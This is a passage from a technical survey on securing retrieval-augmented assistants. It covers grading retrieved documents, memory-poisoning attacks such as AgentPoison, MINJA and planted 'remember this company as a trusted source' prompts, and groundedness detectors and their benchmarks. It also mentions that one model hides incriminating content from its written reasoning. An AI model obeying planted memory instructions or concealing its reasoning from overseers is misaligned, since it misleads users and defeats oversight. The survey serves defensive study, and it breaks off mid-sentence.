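Some designs have a model judge the retrieved documents before using them. Self-RAG (2023) trained a model to produce special labels as it wrote, showing whether it needed to search, whether a passage was relevant and whether the passage supported its last statement. Corrective RAG (2024) used a small separate evaluator. If the evaluator rated the documents highly, the application extracted the useful parts. If it rated them poorly, the application discarded them and searched the web. In unclear cases, the application used both the documents and web results.

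More recent systems build these decisions into the model's reasoning. WebThinker (2025), one of the designs both Choi and Zhu tested, searches when the model identifies a gap in its knowledge. In the Agentic-R set-up that *Backdoor in the Loop* uses, the retriever receives the original question with each new query. This should keep later searches closer to the subject, although the paper's attacks target this set-up.

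Relevance grading would not remove the forged leave page, because the page is relevant. A grader has to judge whether the page is true, and it may rely on the same text and the same training as the answering model. The chance that both accept a forgery is

$$P(\text{both accept}) = P(\text{model accepts}) \times P(\text{grader accepts} \mid \text{model accepts})$$

If each accepts 20% of forgeries and their errors are independent, 4% of forgeries get past both. That share rises to 20% if they err on the same pages, and the grader then adds no protection. Their errors can overlap because a forged page that sounds official can mislead both for the same reason.

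Zhu and colleagues' experiment shows that whether a model catches a false claim depends heavily on the circumstances of the check. The experiment used only false documents that five models with web search had all labelled misleading. The open research agents ran on three of those models, yet they often endorsed the same false conclusions. When labelling, each model had one claim to check and could search the real web, which did not contain the false documents. During the research, the model had many other tasks, and its sources included the false document.

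They then tried two defences. One added an instruction to verify important claims. The other had a second agent check the finished report claim by claim, using the same model and the same contaminated sources. Each defence reduced the number of false conclusions, but some remained even when both were used.

Evidence is mixed on whether simple instructions help against poisoning attacks. *DisarmRAG* (2025) found that common prompts asking a model to correct false information made earlier attacks much less effective on Natural Questions. But in Dahal and Xiong's test, an instruction to be careful made attacks succeed more often, perhaps partly because they used a small model. DisarmRAG's own attack alters the retriever to disable the correction.

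A grader can search for its own evidence, but an attacker can plant documents for that search too. *ADMIT* (2025) presents an attack on fact-checking systems that retrieve evidence. A check is more independent if it uses a source the attacker cannot edit. For the leave question, the application could compare the figure with the personnel department's database, or accept a leave figure only from a page the department published.

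### Memory as a second corpus

When an assistant stores a memory, it adds a document to a collection that it will search later. The user or the model writes the content, and often nobody reviews it. If the assistant in the example saved "This employee has 6 weeks of leave", the error could reappear in a conversation about holiday cover, long after the company removed the forged page.

Attacks on memory differ mainly in what access they require. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assumed that the attacker can write directly to the store, knows the embedding model's weights and can get a special trigger into the user's request. In the main tests, they planted only 20 entries in a driving agent's store of 23,000, 4 in a question-answering agent's store of 10,000 and 2 in a health-records agent's store of 700.

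On average, the agent retrieved only planted entries in 81.2% of tests, and the attack had its intended effect in 62.6%. The paper's abstract gives an average success rate above 80%, which matches the retrieval figure rather than the final effect. Accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by less than one percentage point, so ordinary quality tests would be unlikely to reveal the attack.

In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe MINJA, an attack that adds false records to an agent's memory without direct access to the memory store. They assume that all users share one memory and that the attacker is an ordinary user. The attacker asks questions that lead the agent to record a false association, for example that one patient's data is now under another patient's number. When someone later asks about the first patient,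 the agent retrieves that record as an example and looks up the wrong person.

Across three kinds of agent, 98.2% of attempts to store a malicious record succeeded, and 76.8% of later test questions produced the attacker's result. The attacker usually submitted 15 questions, mixed with 50 from other users on unrelated subjects. Keeping a separate memory for each user would prevent this attack unless the attacker took over a victim's account.

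*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) later found that these rates depended on idealised conditions. The study repeated the attack on a health-records agent, first with an empty memory and then with six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient. The success rate fell from 62% to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini and from 52.94% to 0% with Llama 3.1 8B. In a version with four attack questions, the rates rose to 38% and 27% when the agent retrieved ten memories instead of three.

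The retest doesn't show that MINJA is harmless in practice. It covered one pair of patients, and the attacker asked only two questions in the test with the largest drop. The agent also compared questions by spelling rather than by embeddings. In Dong and colleagues' own tests, as the number of harmless questions rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of health records but stayed above 80% on another set and in a shopping task. Genuine memories seem to help most when they closely match the victim's question, much as correct passages in an ordinary corpus protect an answer.

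In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tracked malicious instructions through five memory systems. They added one instruction to a tool's result in the first session, then had the agent carry out further tasks without interfering again. The next table gives their results for GPT-5.6 Luna on 93 task sequences. "Tuned" means that another model had revised the instruction to suit that memory system.

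| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Followed once retrieved | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 14% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 24% | 20% | 30% |

The share of later tasks affected is the retrieval rate multiplied by the rate at which the agent followed the instruction once it was retrieved. A-MEM and Graphiti stored the instruction almost equally often, and the agent followed retrieved instructions equally often with both, so nearly all the difference between them comes from retrieval. In one case the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the whole instruction, but its search returned only short facts that omitted it.

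Mem0 extracts facts before storing them, which may explain why it kept the instruction less often. *MemPoison* (2026) similarly found that selecting or summarising material before storage weakened the AgentPoison and MINJA attacks. It then introduced an attack designed to survive this processing.

The instruction also spread to other memory entries. In 18–40% of the later tasks where an untuned instruction reappeared, at least one copy came from an entry that the system had written or changed after the first session. Deleting the original entry would leave those copies in place.

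Yang and colleagues ran a harder test in which the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations. The attack then affected fewer later tasks in every system, between 0% and 5.3%. But in Memora, it still affected at least one later task in 45% of the sequences. So even when the rate per task is low, many users can eventually receive an affected answer.

### Promotional memories outside the laboratory

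Companies already try to influence assistants' memories. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported finding 50 different promotional prompts from 31 companies in links in email traffic over 60 days. The companies placed the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links. Clicking the link opens an assistant with text already entered as the user's request, as in SearchLeak. The text contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

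These were real businesses, in fields including finance and health. The count covers attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many assistants stored the text. Success varied between assistants and over time as their protections changed.

Microsoft advises users to look through their AI assistant's stored memories and delete any they don't recognise. It also suggests that security teams search for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". That search would find the prompts Microsoft collected, but a company could easily phrase its request without those words.

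### Checks before a memory is stored

The simplest check is a rule about who can create each kind of memory. An assistant can save a preference that the user states directly, but treat one found in a document as a claim about the user. This rule alone would not stop a "Summarize with AI" link, because the link's text arrives as the user's own request, so the application must also record that the text came from a link. For other facts, the assistant can save the source and an expiry date with the text, so that "6 weeks" doesn't become a permanent fact about the employee. The application can also ask the user to approve new memories.

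A classifier can look for suspicious content. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o check the questions in their attack. When its instructions described the patient-switching trick, it caught 261 of 270 attack questions on the two sets of health records, but none of the 225 in the shopping and general-knowledge tasks. When told to flag any potential risk, it caught 244 of the health-record attack questions and 82 of the others, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions on one set of health records.

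Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues instead gave each proposed memory a trust score between 0 and 1, which combined checks of the agent's code, its relevance to the question and its answer. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 proposed memories, which kept out malicious ones but left the store empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, of which 54 were malicious. Because every accepted memory had a score of 1, a second filter at retrieval that used the same scores could not have separated the malicious memories from the rest. The researchers suggest checking claims against a database that users cannot change. For a switched patient number, that would be the patient register.

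*Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes an attack that checking memories one at a time can miss, because it uses several stored experiences that are each harmless by themselves. For example, one memory might lead the leave assistant to prefer the newest page on a subject, and another might lead it to skip the slow official archive. Together, they make the assistant more likely to use a newly forged page. An application therefore also needs to check the combination of memories it retrieves for a task.

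Comparing stored memories with one another can expose an unusual one, but this doesn't suit every system. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that one such defence, A-MemGuard, compares lines of reasoning, which a store of short facts doesn't contain. Removing duplicates is easier and would stop one earlier attack that had to store the same text hundreds of times. *SMSR* (2026) proposes a defence with a mathematical guarantee that relies partly on genuine memories diluting malicious ones. That protection would be weakest for a new user, who has few stored memories.

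### The content of a trace

For every query, note and memory, a useful trace records the identifiers of the documents and earlier notes that were in the model's context at the time. It should include any documents that a grader rejected, with the score and the threshold, because the grader may have removed a genuine policy by mistake. It should also record the versions of the model, prompt and retriever, since a change to any of them can alter the next search.

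When an application retrieves a web page, it needs to save the text it received, or at least a hash (a short code that changes if the text changes), along with the address. *Security of Deep Research Agents* explains that attackers can recognise requests from an agent's software and send the agent a different page from the one people see, so an employee who follows the citation would find nothing wrong. A hash can show that the two versions differ, but the saved text is needed to see what the model read.

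A memory's record should list the conversation and documents it came from, every later change, and any new memories the system wrote after retrieving it. Without these links, an administrator who deletes a poisoned memory cannot find its copies.

The list of available documents doesn't show which ones changed the answer. The model's written reasoning is also an incomplete record of what drove its answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can control this reasoning more than its predecessor could and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. To measure a document's influence, a developer can run the same question several times with the document and several times without it, then compare the queries, notes, answers and stored memories. Repeating the runs matters because a model may write different queries even when nothing has changed.

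The same method can test the whole process before employees use it. The developer puts a harmless false fact in a test corpus, such as an invented name for a leave form, and counts how often it reaches each step. If the name appears in 40 of 100 sets of notes but only 5 answers, checking only the answers would understate the problem. If it also appears in 30 stored memories, the check on memory needs attention first.

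## Checking the answer against the retrieved documents

The last text to check is the answer. A groundedness check tests whether the retrieved documents support each claim in it. This can catch a model that copies 16 as 6 or adds a detail from memory, but it can't detect errors in the documents because it only compares the answer with them.

### Support and truth

The table shows four answers the company assistant might give an employee about parental leave. In the second row, the retriever returned the forged page and missed the official policy.

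| Claim in the answer | Retrieved documents | True? | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You get 16 weeks" | The official policy gives 16 weeks | Yes | Pass |
| "You get 6 weeks" | The forged page gives 6 weeks | No | Pass |
| "The company keeps paying into your pension" | Nothing about pensions | Yes | Flag |
| "You can split the leave into three blocks" | Nothing about splitting leave | No | Flag |

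The check passes the false "6 weeks" but flags the pension claim, which is true.

Some researchers want checks to flag claims that are true but unsupported by the retrieved documents. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks whether a subscription includes priority email support. The answer varies between plans and changes over time, so the company's current documents are a better source than the model's memory.

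### From claims to a verdict

Yu and colleagues' method, RT4CHART, checks an answer claim by claim. Suppose the assistant writes, "You get 16 weeks of parental leave on full pay, and your head of department has to approve it." The policy page gives 16 weeks. The guide to filing a request requires the head of department's approval for any absence of more than 12 weeks. None of the retrieved pages mentions pay. The method then works as follows:

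1. A language model splits each sentence into claims that make sense on their own, keeping negations, quantities and dates. It doesn't see the documents, so they can't influence how it reads the answer.
2. A second prompt compares each claim with short, overlapping stretches of the documents, 25 sentences long by default. Each comparison finds support, a contradiction or no evidence. If any stretch contradicts the claim, its provisional label is "contradicted". Otherwise, one supporting stretch is enough.
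3. The model judges each claim again with all the documents in view, to find evidence that is spread over several places.
4. The method combines the verdicts. A single claim without support is enough to flag the answer.

| Claim | Policy page | Filing guide | Provisional label | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parental leave lasts 16 weeks | Support | No evidence | Supported | Supported |
| Parental leave is on full pay | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Unsupported |
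| The head of department has to approve parental leave | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Supported |

The two pages together support the claim about approval, because 16 weeks is more than 12, but neither page supports it alone. The answer as a whole fails because of the claim about pay.

The rule that one bad claim fails the answer makes false alarms more likely in long answers. If the check wrongly flags 5% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, it will flag 14% of fully supported answers with three claims and 37% of those with nine. A developer can instead pass an answer if only a small share of it is suspect, but this also lets through long answers with one serious error.

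Conflicting documents cause a different kind of false alarm. If the retriever returns both the official policy and the forged page, the forgery contradicts the correct claim of 16 weeks, and the provisional label becomes "contradicted". The third step, which judges the claim again using all the documents, can overrule this label. But Yu and colleagues found that their method sometimes flagged faithful answers when the documents disagreed, so a forged page could get the correct answer blocked. The method also missed some changes in certainty, such as when an answer changed "may" to "will".

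### Four kinds of detector

RT4CHART uses a general language model for every step, but developers have several other options.

| Detector | What it reads | What it returns | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model, such as MiniCheck | A claim and a document | Whether the document supports the claim | One run for each pair of claim and document |
| Token-level detector, such as LettuceDetect | The documents, the question and the whole answer | A label for each token in the answer | One run of a small model, after training on answers with marked errors |
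| Language model as judge | The same texts, with instructions | A verdict, often with an explanation | One or more calls to a large model |
| Internal-signal method, such as ReDeEP | The generating model's internal calculations | A score for each token, passage or answer | Access to the model's weights, and sometimes heavy computation |

An entailment model judges whether one text implies another. It suits the third step of a claim-by-claim check, but another program has to split the answer into claims first. Vectara sells a detector of this general type that compares the whole answer with all the documents and returns one score. That is simpler, but the score doesn't show which claim is wrong.

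LettuceDetect marks the suspect words, such as "on full pay", but doesn't identify the passage that contradicts them. Its two versions have 150 million and 396 million parameters, far fewer than most language models used as judges.

Vukovic, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* that a judge with a single prompt reads 800 to 1,800 tokens per answer. Their method, TeQHallu, has a language model turn the documents into a database and then query it to check the answer, which takes five prompts and 4,500 to 9,700 tokens. RT4CHART cost about one US cent per answer with GPT-4o mini.

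Internal-signal methods look for signs that the model was not using the documents when it wrote a passage. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trace each part of the answer back to the earlier text that most influenced it. Supported passages tend to depend on the documents, while unsupported ones depend more on what the model has just written. A small classifier then uses each passage and the text that influenced it to predict whether the passage is faulty. This requires extra calculations inside the model for every token, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge is slow. Companies that rent a commercial model usually can't apply these methods to it because they can't see its internal calculations.

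### Results on RAGTruth

Researchers test most detectors in this field on RAGTruth, a dataset that Niu, Wu and colleagues published in 2024. It contains about 18,000 answers from six language models, in which people marked every word or phrase they judged unsupported or contradicted. Researchers often call these hallucinations. The answers come from three tasks: answering questions from web passages, summarising news articles, and describing businesses from structured Yelp data.

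Papers on these detectors usually report precision, the share of flagged answers that really contain an error. They combine it with recall, which is 100% minus the miss rate, in an F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The next table uses the comparison by Vukovic and colleagues, who took some of the figures from earlier papers.

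| Detector | Precision, question answering | Miss rate, question answering | Average F1, all three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one prompt | 30.1% | 2.5% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, claim by claim | 35.0% | 7.5% | 65.7% |
| TeQHallu with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.8% | 7.5% | 71.3% |
| ReDeEP with Llama 3 8B | 55.1% | 24.4% | 61.0% |
| LettuceDetect, large version | 65.9% | 25.0% | 72.8% |
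| RAG-HAT (Llama 3 8B trained to find errors) | 76.5% | 26.9% | 78.0% |

Judged by RAGTruth's labels, Gemini with one prompt caught nearly every faulty answer but raised more than two false alarms for each correct alarm. The detectors trained on RAGTruth raised fewer false alarms but missed about a quarter of the faulty answers.

Results for internal-signal methods vary widely. With Llama 2 13B, ReDeEP's F1 was 94.2% on business descriptions, 43.9% on question answering and 38.0% on summaries. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate comparison on answers by the same Llama model, in which ReDeEP reached an AUROC of 0.82 and TSV, another internal-signal method, reached 0.85. The paper's own method, which compares names, numbers and noun phrases with the retrieved evidence, reached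 0.88. Comparing numbers is well suited to catching copying errors such as 6 for 16, because the rest of the sentence matches the source.

F1 scores are hard to compare across test sets because they depend on the share of answers that are faulty. Hu and colleagues reported an F1 of 76.6% on answers by a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. Of those 989 answers, 510 were faulty, so a detector that flagged every answer would have scored 68%. SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with other answers to the same question, scored slightly below 68%.

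Precision also depends on the share of answers that are faulty. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports annotated errors in 51.2% of Llama 2 7B's answers to RAGTruth's questions but in only 4.4% of GPT-4's. A detector that misses 25% of faulty answers and flags 10% of sound ones would have a precision of 89% on the Llama answers and 26% on the GPT-4 answers. A company that switches to a better model but keeps the same detector can therefore expect a larger share of its alarms to be false.

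### Errors missing from the annotations

All these figures are accurate only if RAGTruth's annotators found every error, but later annotators found many more. For a revised test set called RAGTruth++, two annotators independently reviewed 408 of the answers, and the number of passages marked as faulty rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then revised the labels for 2,675 answers across all three tasks. They found 1.68 times as many faulty answers as the original annotators and 3.1 times as many faulty passages.

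Many of the missed errors are small. One source described 100 people who fell ill, 95 of them passengers and five crew, but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". In another case, the model changed the name "Joe Doe" to the more familiar "John Doe". Generalisations that went further than the source were the most common type, at 39% of the added passages. Errors in numbers or logic made up 25%, and inferences stated as facts made up 18%.

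Missing labels make a detector's precision look lower than it is. If a detector flags 100 answers and the original labels mark 60 of them as faulty, its measured precision is 60%. If reviewers find errors in 25 of the other 40 answers, the true precision is 85%.

The measured miss rate can also be too low. Suppose the original labels marked 80 answers as faulty and the detector missed 20 of them, or 25%. If the true number of faulty answers is 1.68 times as high, about 134, the detector caught 85 of them and missed 37%. Gemini's poor precision in the earlier table may therefore be partly due to it flagging real errors that the annotators overlooked. Detectors trained on the original labels may also have learned to ignore small errors.

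Yu and colleagues tested several detectors on the revised labels.

| Detector | Precision, RAGTruth++ | Miss rate, RAGTruth++ | Precision, 2,675 answers | Miss rate, 2,675 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | 84.5% | 28.2% | 78.1% | 8.0% |
| LettuceDetect | 92.1% | 76.7% | 90.7% | 45.5% |
| Vectara | 100% | 73.1% | 89.4% | 39.2% |

LettuceDetect and Vectara were usually right when they flagged an answer, but they missed many faulty ones. RT4CHART's results depended on which language model it used. With GLM-4.7 instead of GPT-4o mini, it missed fewer than 2% of faulty answers on both sets, but its precision on the larger set fell to 66.3%.

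They also tested whether checking claims separately helps. On RAGTruth++, a single prompt asking GPT-4o mini for all the faulty passages at once had an F1 of 72.7% for flagging answers, close to RT4CHART's 77.6%. But it was much worse at locating the faulty words, with an F1 of 8.1% compared with 40.4%. A company may not need the longer procedure if it only wants to know how often its answers contain errors, but it does if it wants to correct them.

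The larger set of revised labels is not fully independent of the detector it favours, because Yu and colleagues both developed RT4CHART and decided the labels. They used a language model to find answers where the original labels looked wrong, then two of them reviewed those 1,546 cases. In a sample of 70 answers where the model agreed with the original labels, more than 98% of the labels were correct. That is reassuring, but labels from an outside group would be stronger evidence.

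### Longer documents and newer models

RAGTruth's question-answering passages average about 1,300 characters, much less text than a commercial RAG service may retrieve. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a test set whose examples average 9,300 characters of source text, with a maximum of 94,000. Its 3,224 examples come from encyclopedia, web, medical and other sources, and people labelled each one up to six times. About 35% contain errors, but this isn't a natural error rate, because Chen and colleagues picked questions on which a model's answers differed from the reference answers.

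A simple prompt to a language model was competitive with specialised detectors on this kind of data, though all the detectors had a lot of room for improvement. Artificial errors were much easier to find than natural ones. A detector that Chen and colleagues trained reached an F1 of 99.6% on a test set where a model was used to generate false answers on purpose, but only 66–69% on sets with natural errors. A company that tests a detector by inserting errors into good answers could therefore greatly overestimate how well it finds natural ones.

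Results from other fields are mixed. On questions about car manuals, Jia and colleagues' method had about the same AUROC as on RAGTruth. On dialogues in which an assistant helps a user with a task such as making a booking, TeQHallu's F1 was 58%, compared with 71% on RAGTruth. The dialogue test also differed from RAGTruth in that TeQHallu had no separate documents and built its database from the conversation.

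RAGTruth's answers also come from models that are now old. *LEMON* (2026) extends the data to three newer models, but it used a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, rather than people to label their errors. In another experiment, a judge using the same model reported errors in 74% of the answers that human annotators had marked as clean. The two projects used different prompts, so *LEMON*'s labels may have a different error rate, but a detector that scores well on them may only be reproducing Qwen's judgments.

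### When the documents do not contain the answer

A developer can first check whether the retrieved documents contain enough information to answer the question. This is a stricter test than relevance. If an employee asks whether parental leave is paid, the official policy in the example is relevant but insufficient, because it doesn't mention pay. A sufficiency check needs only the question and the documents, so the application can run it before the model writes an answer.

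| | The assistant answers | The assistant declines |
|---|---|---|
| Documents are sufficient | A groundedness check can test the claims | The employee misses information that was available |
| Documents are insufficient | The answer relies on memory or invention | The correct response |

A groundedness check that looks only for claims about leave can miss an unnecessary refusal such as "The documents don't give the length of leave." That sentence is a claim about the documents, and the policy page contradicts it. Vukovic and colleagues describe an unnecessary refusal in RAGTruth. A model was asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and it replied that the passages didn't allow it to determine the average, although they gave a typical range of $100 to $300 per square foot. TeQHallu found those figures in its database and flagged the reply.

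When the documents are insufficient, an application can search again with a different query, which helps if the page exists but ranked too low. It can ask the user for a missing detail, such as the country they work in. It can answer from the model's memory and label the answer as unsourced, which may be reasonable for general knowledge but not for one company's leave policy. Or it can tell the employee that it didn't find the information and refer them to the personnel department.

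Retrieved documents answer only part of many questions. If an employee asks how long parental leave lasts and whether it is paid, and the documents give only the length, the assistant should answer 16 weeks and say that it found nothing about pay. A single verdict of "insufficient" for the whole question would lead the assistant to withhold the length too. The developer can avoid this by splitting the question into parts and checking each one.

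The check should run after any document filter, because the filter may have removed the only page with the answer. The check does not protect against forged pages. If the retriever returns only the forgery, the documents are sufficient to support a confident answer of 6 weeks.

Irrelevant passages are a useful test of whether a model declines to answer when it should. *CORTEX* (2026) uses the HalluRAG data set, in which models answered questions from either relevant or irrelevant parts of Wikipedia. GPT-4o labelled the errors sentence by sentence, so the labels may be incomplete. Irrelevant passages are also an easy test, since a model is more likely to make up a missing detail when the page is about the right subject.

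### Responding to a failed check

Suppose the check has flagged "on full pay" in the three-claim answer. The application could respond in four ways.

| Response | What the employee reads | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block the answer | "I can't answer that question" | The employee loses two correct claims |
| Abstain on the unsupported part | "You get 16 weeks, and your head of department has to approve it. I found nothing about pay" | A wrong verdict hides a correct claim |
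| Cite sources | The full answer, with links for two claims and a warning beside "on full pay" | The employee may ignore the warning |
| Repair the answer | "You get 16 weeks, and your head of department has to approve it" | The employee doesn't learn that the pay is uncertain |

Blocking flagged answers is practical only if false alarms are rare. If an application had used the single-prompt Gemini judge on RAGTruth's questions and blocked every answer it flagged, it would have withheld about 2.3 answers without annotated errors for each faulty one.

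Citations let employees check claims themselves, but a detector may cite the wrong passage. On contradictions that RT4CHART had correctly detected, the evidence it cited matched the annotators' evidence with an F1 of only 54.8%. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) notes that RAGTruth's original labels don't link the text of an answer to the source text behind it. Those labels therefore can't be used to test citations. Even a correct citation shows that a document supports a claim but doesn't show that the document caused the model to make it.

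Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared three kinds of repair on 916 RAGTruth answers that a trained detector had flagged. They split the answers into 7,926 claims and had a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, judge whether the source supported each one. They turned its reply into a score:

$$P(\text{support}) = \frac{P(\text{"Yes"})}{P(\text{"Yes"}) + P(\text{"No"})}$$

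Three repair methods handled claims that scored below 0.5. The simplest deleted the claim. The second replaced it with the closest text from the source, or deleted the claim if that text failed a further check. The third had a smaller model rewrite the claim, and fell back on replacement or deletion if the rewrite failed. The further check rejected any new number, date or name that was not in the source.

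When a claim gave both an arrest date and a possible 15-year prison term, and the source supported only the prison term, deleting the claim removed both facts, while replacing or rewriting it kept the prison term. But replacement could also fail badly, as in one restaurant description where it swapped a claim about the atmosphere for a source sentence about the menu.

Three language models then judged whether each repaired answer still contained an error. The last three columns give the share of answers in which each judge found an error.

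| Response | Claims kept | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked the methods in the same order. Deletion removed the most errors but also the most text, keeping 64.3% on average, compared with 80.1% for rewriting. The judges' error rates are unreliable, because before any repair they found errors in between 74% and 98% of the answers that RAGTruth's annotators had marked as clean. Some of those may be real errors that the annotators missed, but Gemma found errors in nearly every answer.

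The repairs also changed answers that may have been fine. Of the 916 flagged answers, 176 had no annotated error, and the system edited 83.5% of these. The cause was the threshold of 0.5 for flagging claims. The scoring model ranked unsupported claims well, with an AUROC of 0.88, but at that threshold only 40% of the claims it flagged overlapped with an annotated error. It also flagged about 27% of the claims that had no annotated error. The answers averaged nearly nine claims each, so most answers without an annotated error had at least one claim flagged. RAGTruth's missing labels make it impossible to know how many of these edits did harm.

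Mulakkayala and colleagues did not measure whether the repaired answers were still useful, so their results don't show which method readers would prefer. An application that deleted every claim would have no unsupported content left, but its answers would be useless. Deletion can also make an answer misleading. Suppose the assistant writes, "You get 16 weeks of leave, unless you are in your first year", and the retriever has missed the page on eligibility. The exception is true but unsupported by the retrieved documents, and deleting it would lead a new employee to expect leave that the company won't grant.

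Repair is most dangerous when the documents are false. Suppose the retriever returns only the forged page, but the model correctly answers "16 weeks" using an earlier conversation. The check finds that the page contradicts this answer, and a repair that uses source text changes it to "6 weeks", so the employee gets the wrong figure. An application should therefore not automatically replace a contradicted claim unless it has identified who published the contradicting document.

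## Combining the checks and tracing a bad answer to its source

A company that runs several of these checks has to decide which alarms to act on, because poisoned documents are rare and most alarms are false. It also needs a way to find the cause when a wrong answer gets past every check. Tracing has an advantage over filtering because it starts from an answer known to be wrong, so each document it examines is far more likely to be at fault.

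### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose the assistant retrieves 100,000 documents a day, five for each of 20,000 questions, and 10 of them are poisoned. A document filter with a miss rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 1% catches 8 of the 10, but it also flags about 1,000 genuine documents. With $\pi$ for the share of documents that are poisoned, $m$ for the miss rate and $f$ for the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

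$$\frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m)+(1-\pi)f} \approx \frac{8}{8+1000} \approx 0.8\%$$

Lowering the filter's miss rate would barely help, because even if it caught all 10, only 1% of its alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, or one genuine document in 12,500. The lowest average false-positive rate in Kumar and Sahaym's comparison of filters was 0.3%, and the filter that achieved it missed every PoisonedRAG passage.

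If the application blocks flagged documents automatically, nobody has to review them, but about 4.9% of answers lose at least one genuine document, assuming false alarms are independent.

There may be fewer pages to review than alarms, because popular pages are retrieved many times a day. A filter that judges each page by itself gives the same result every time, so 1,000 false alarms might come from only 30 pages. Staff can review each of those pages once and approve it until someone edits it. But the 10 poisoned documents may also be one page retrieved 10 times, so the filter would catch all 10 or none.

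Another remedy is to run a more careful check on whatever the filter flags. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, recommend their detector, TRACE, only as a first screening, because false alerts outnumber real ones when attacks are rare. Suppose the follow-up check misses 10% of the flagged forgeries and flags 2% of the flagged genuine documents again, independently of the filter. About 7 real alarms and 20 false ones remain, so 26% are real, but the combined miss rate rises from 20% to 28%.

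### Setting a threshold from the cost of errors

A filter's threshold should depend on how much harm each kind of error does.

| Threshold | Forgeries caught | Forgeries missed | Genuine documents blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 2 | 1,000 |
| High | 4 | 6 | 100 |

The low threshold catches four more forgeries and blocks 900 more genuine documents. If a missed forgery does $\rho$ times as much harm as a blocked genuine document, the low threshold is better when $4\rho > 900$, or $\rho > 225$. The ratio may be that high for parental leave, where a wrong figure can disrupt a family's plans, but not for the canteen's opening hours. The company can therefore use different thresholds for different subjects.

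The formula from Kumar and Sahaym described earlier, which blocks a document when its probability of forgery reaches $1/(1+\rho)$, requires scores that are accurate probabilities. A classifier trained on equal numbers of forged and genuine documents gives scores that are much too high when forgeries are rare. With $p_0$ for its score and $\pi_0$ for the share of forgeries in its training data, the corrected probability $p$ satisfies

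$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

If the classifier gives a page a score of 99% and one document in 10,000 is forged, the corrected probability that the page is forged is about 1%. Blocking it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 101 times as bad as a false alarm. Kumar and Sahaym's own classifier had a milder version of this problem, because they calibrated it on documents of which 34% were forged and used it on sets where between 9% and 75% were forged.

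The company can also send uncertain documents to a person. Suppose a review costs $c$ times as much as blocking a genuine document, and the reviewer is always right. Compared with the expected costs of $\rho p$ for admitting the document and $1-p$ for blocking it, a review is the cheapest choice when

$$\frac{c}{\rho} < p < 1-c$$

With $\rho = 10$ and $c = 0.2$, the application admits documents scoring below 2%, blocks those scoring above 80% and sends the rest for review. Kumar and Sahaym include the review option in their model but did not use it in their main tests. In 12 of the 26 conditions in those tests, their cost-based threshold changed no decisions, because clues in the artificial forgeries had pushed the scores to the extremes.

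### Several checks in series

If an answer must pass every check, the false alarms add up. Three independent checks that each flag 2% of good answers stop

$$1 - 0.98^3 \approx 5.9\%$$

of them, or nearly 1,200 a day if almost all 20,000 answers are good. With six checks the figure is 11.4%. Overlap reduces the loss, and if all three checks flag the same good answers, they stop only 2%. A developer who wants to lose at most 2% in any case has to set each of three checks to flag no more than about 0.67%.

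Miss rates multiply in the same way if the checks fail independently. Three checks that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss 0.8%. In practice they often fail on the same attacks, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose half of all attacks are crude and half are careful, and each of three checks misses 5% of the crude ones and 75% of the careful ones. Each check then misses 40% overall, and multiplying those averages suggests a combined miss rate of 6.4%. The actual figure is

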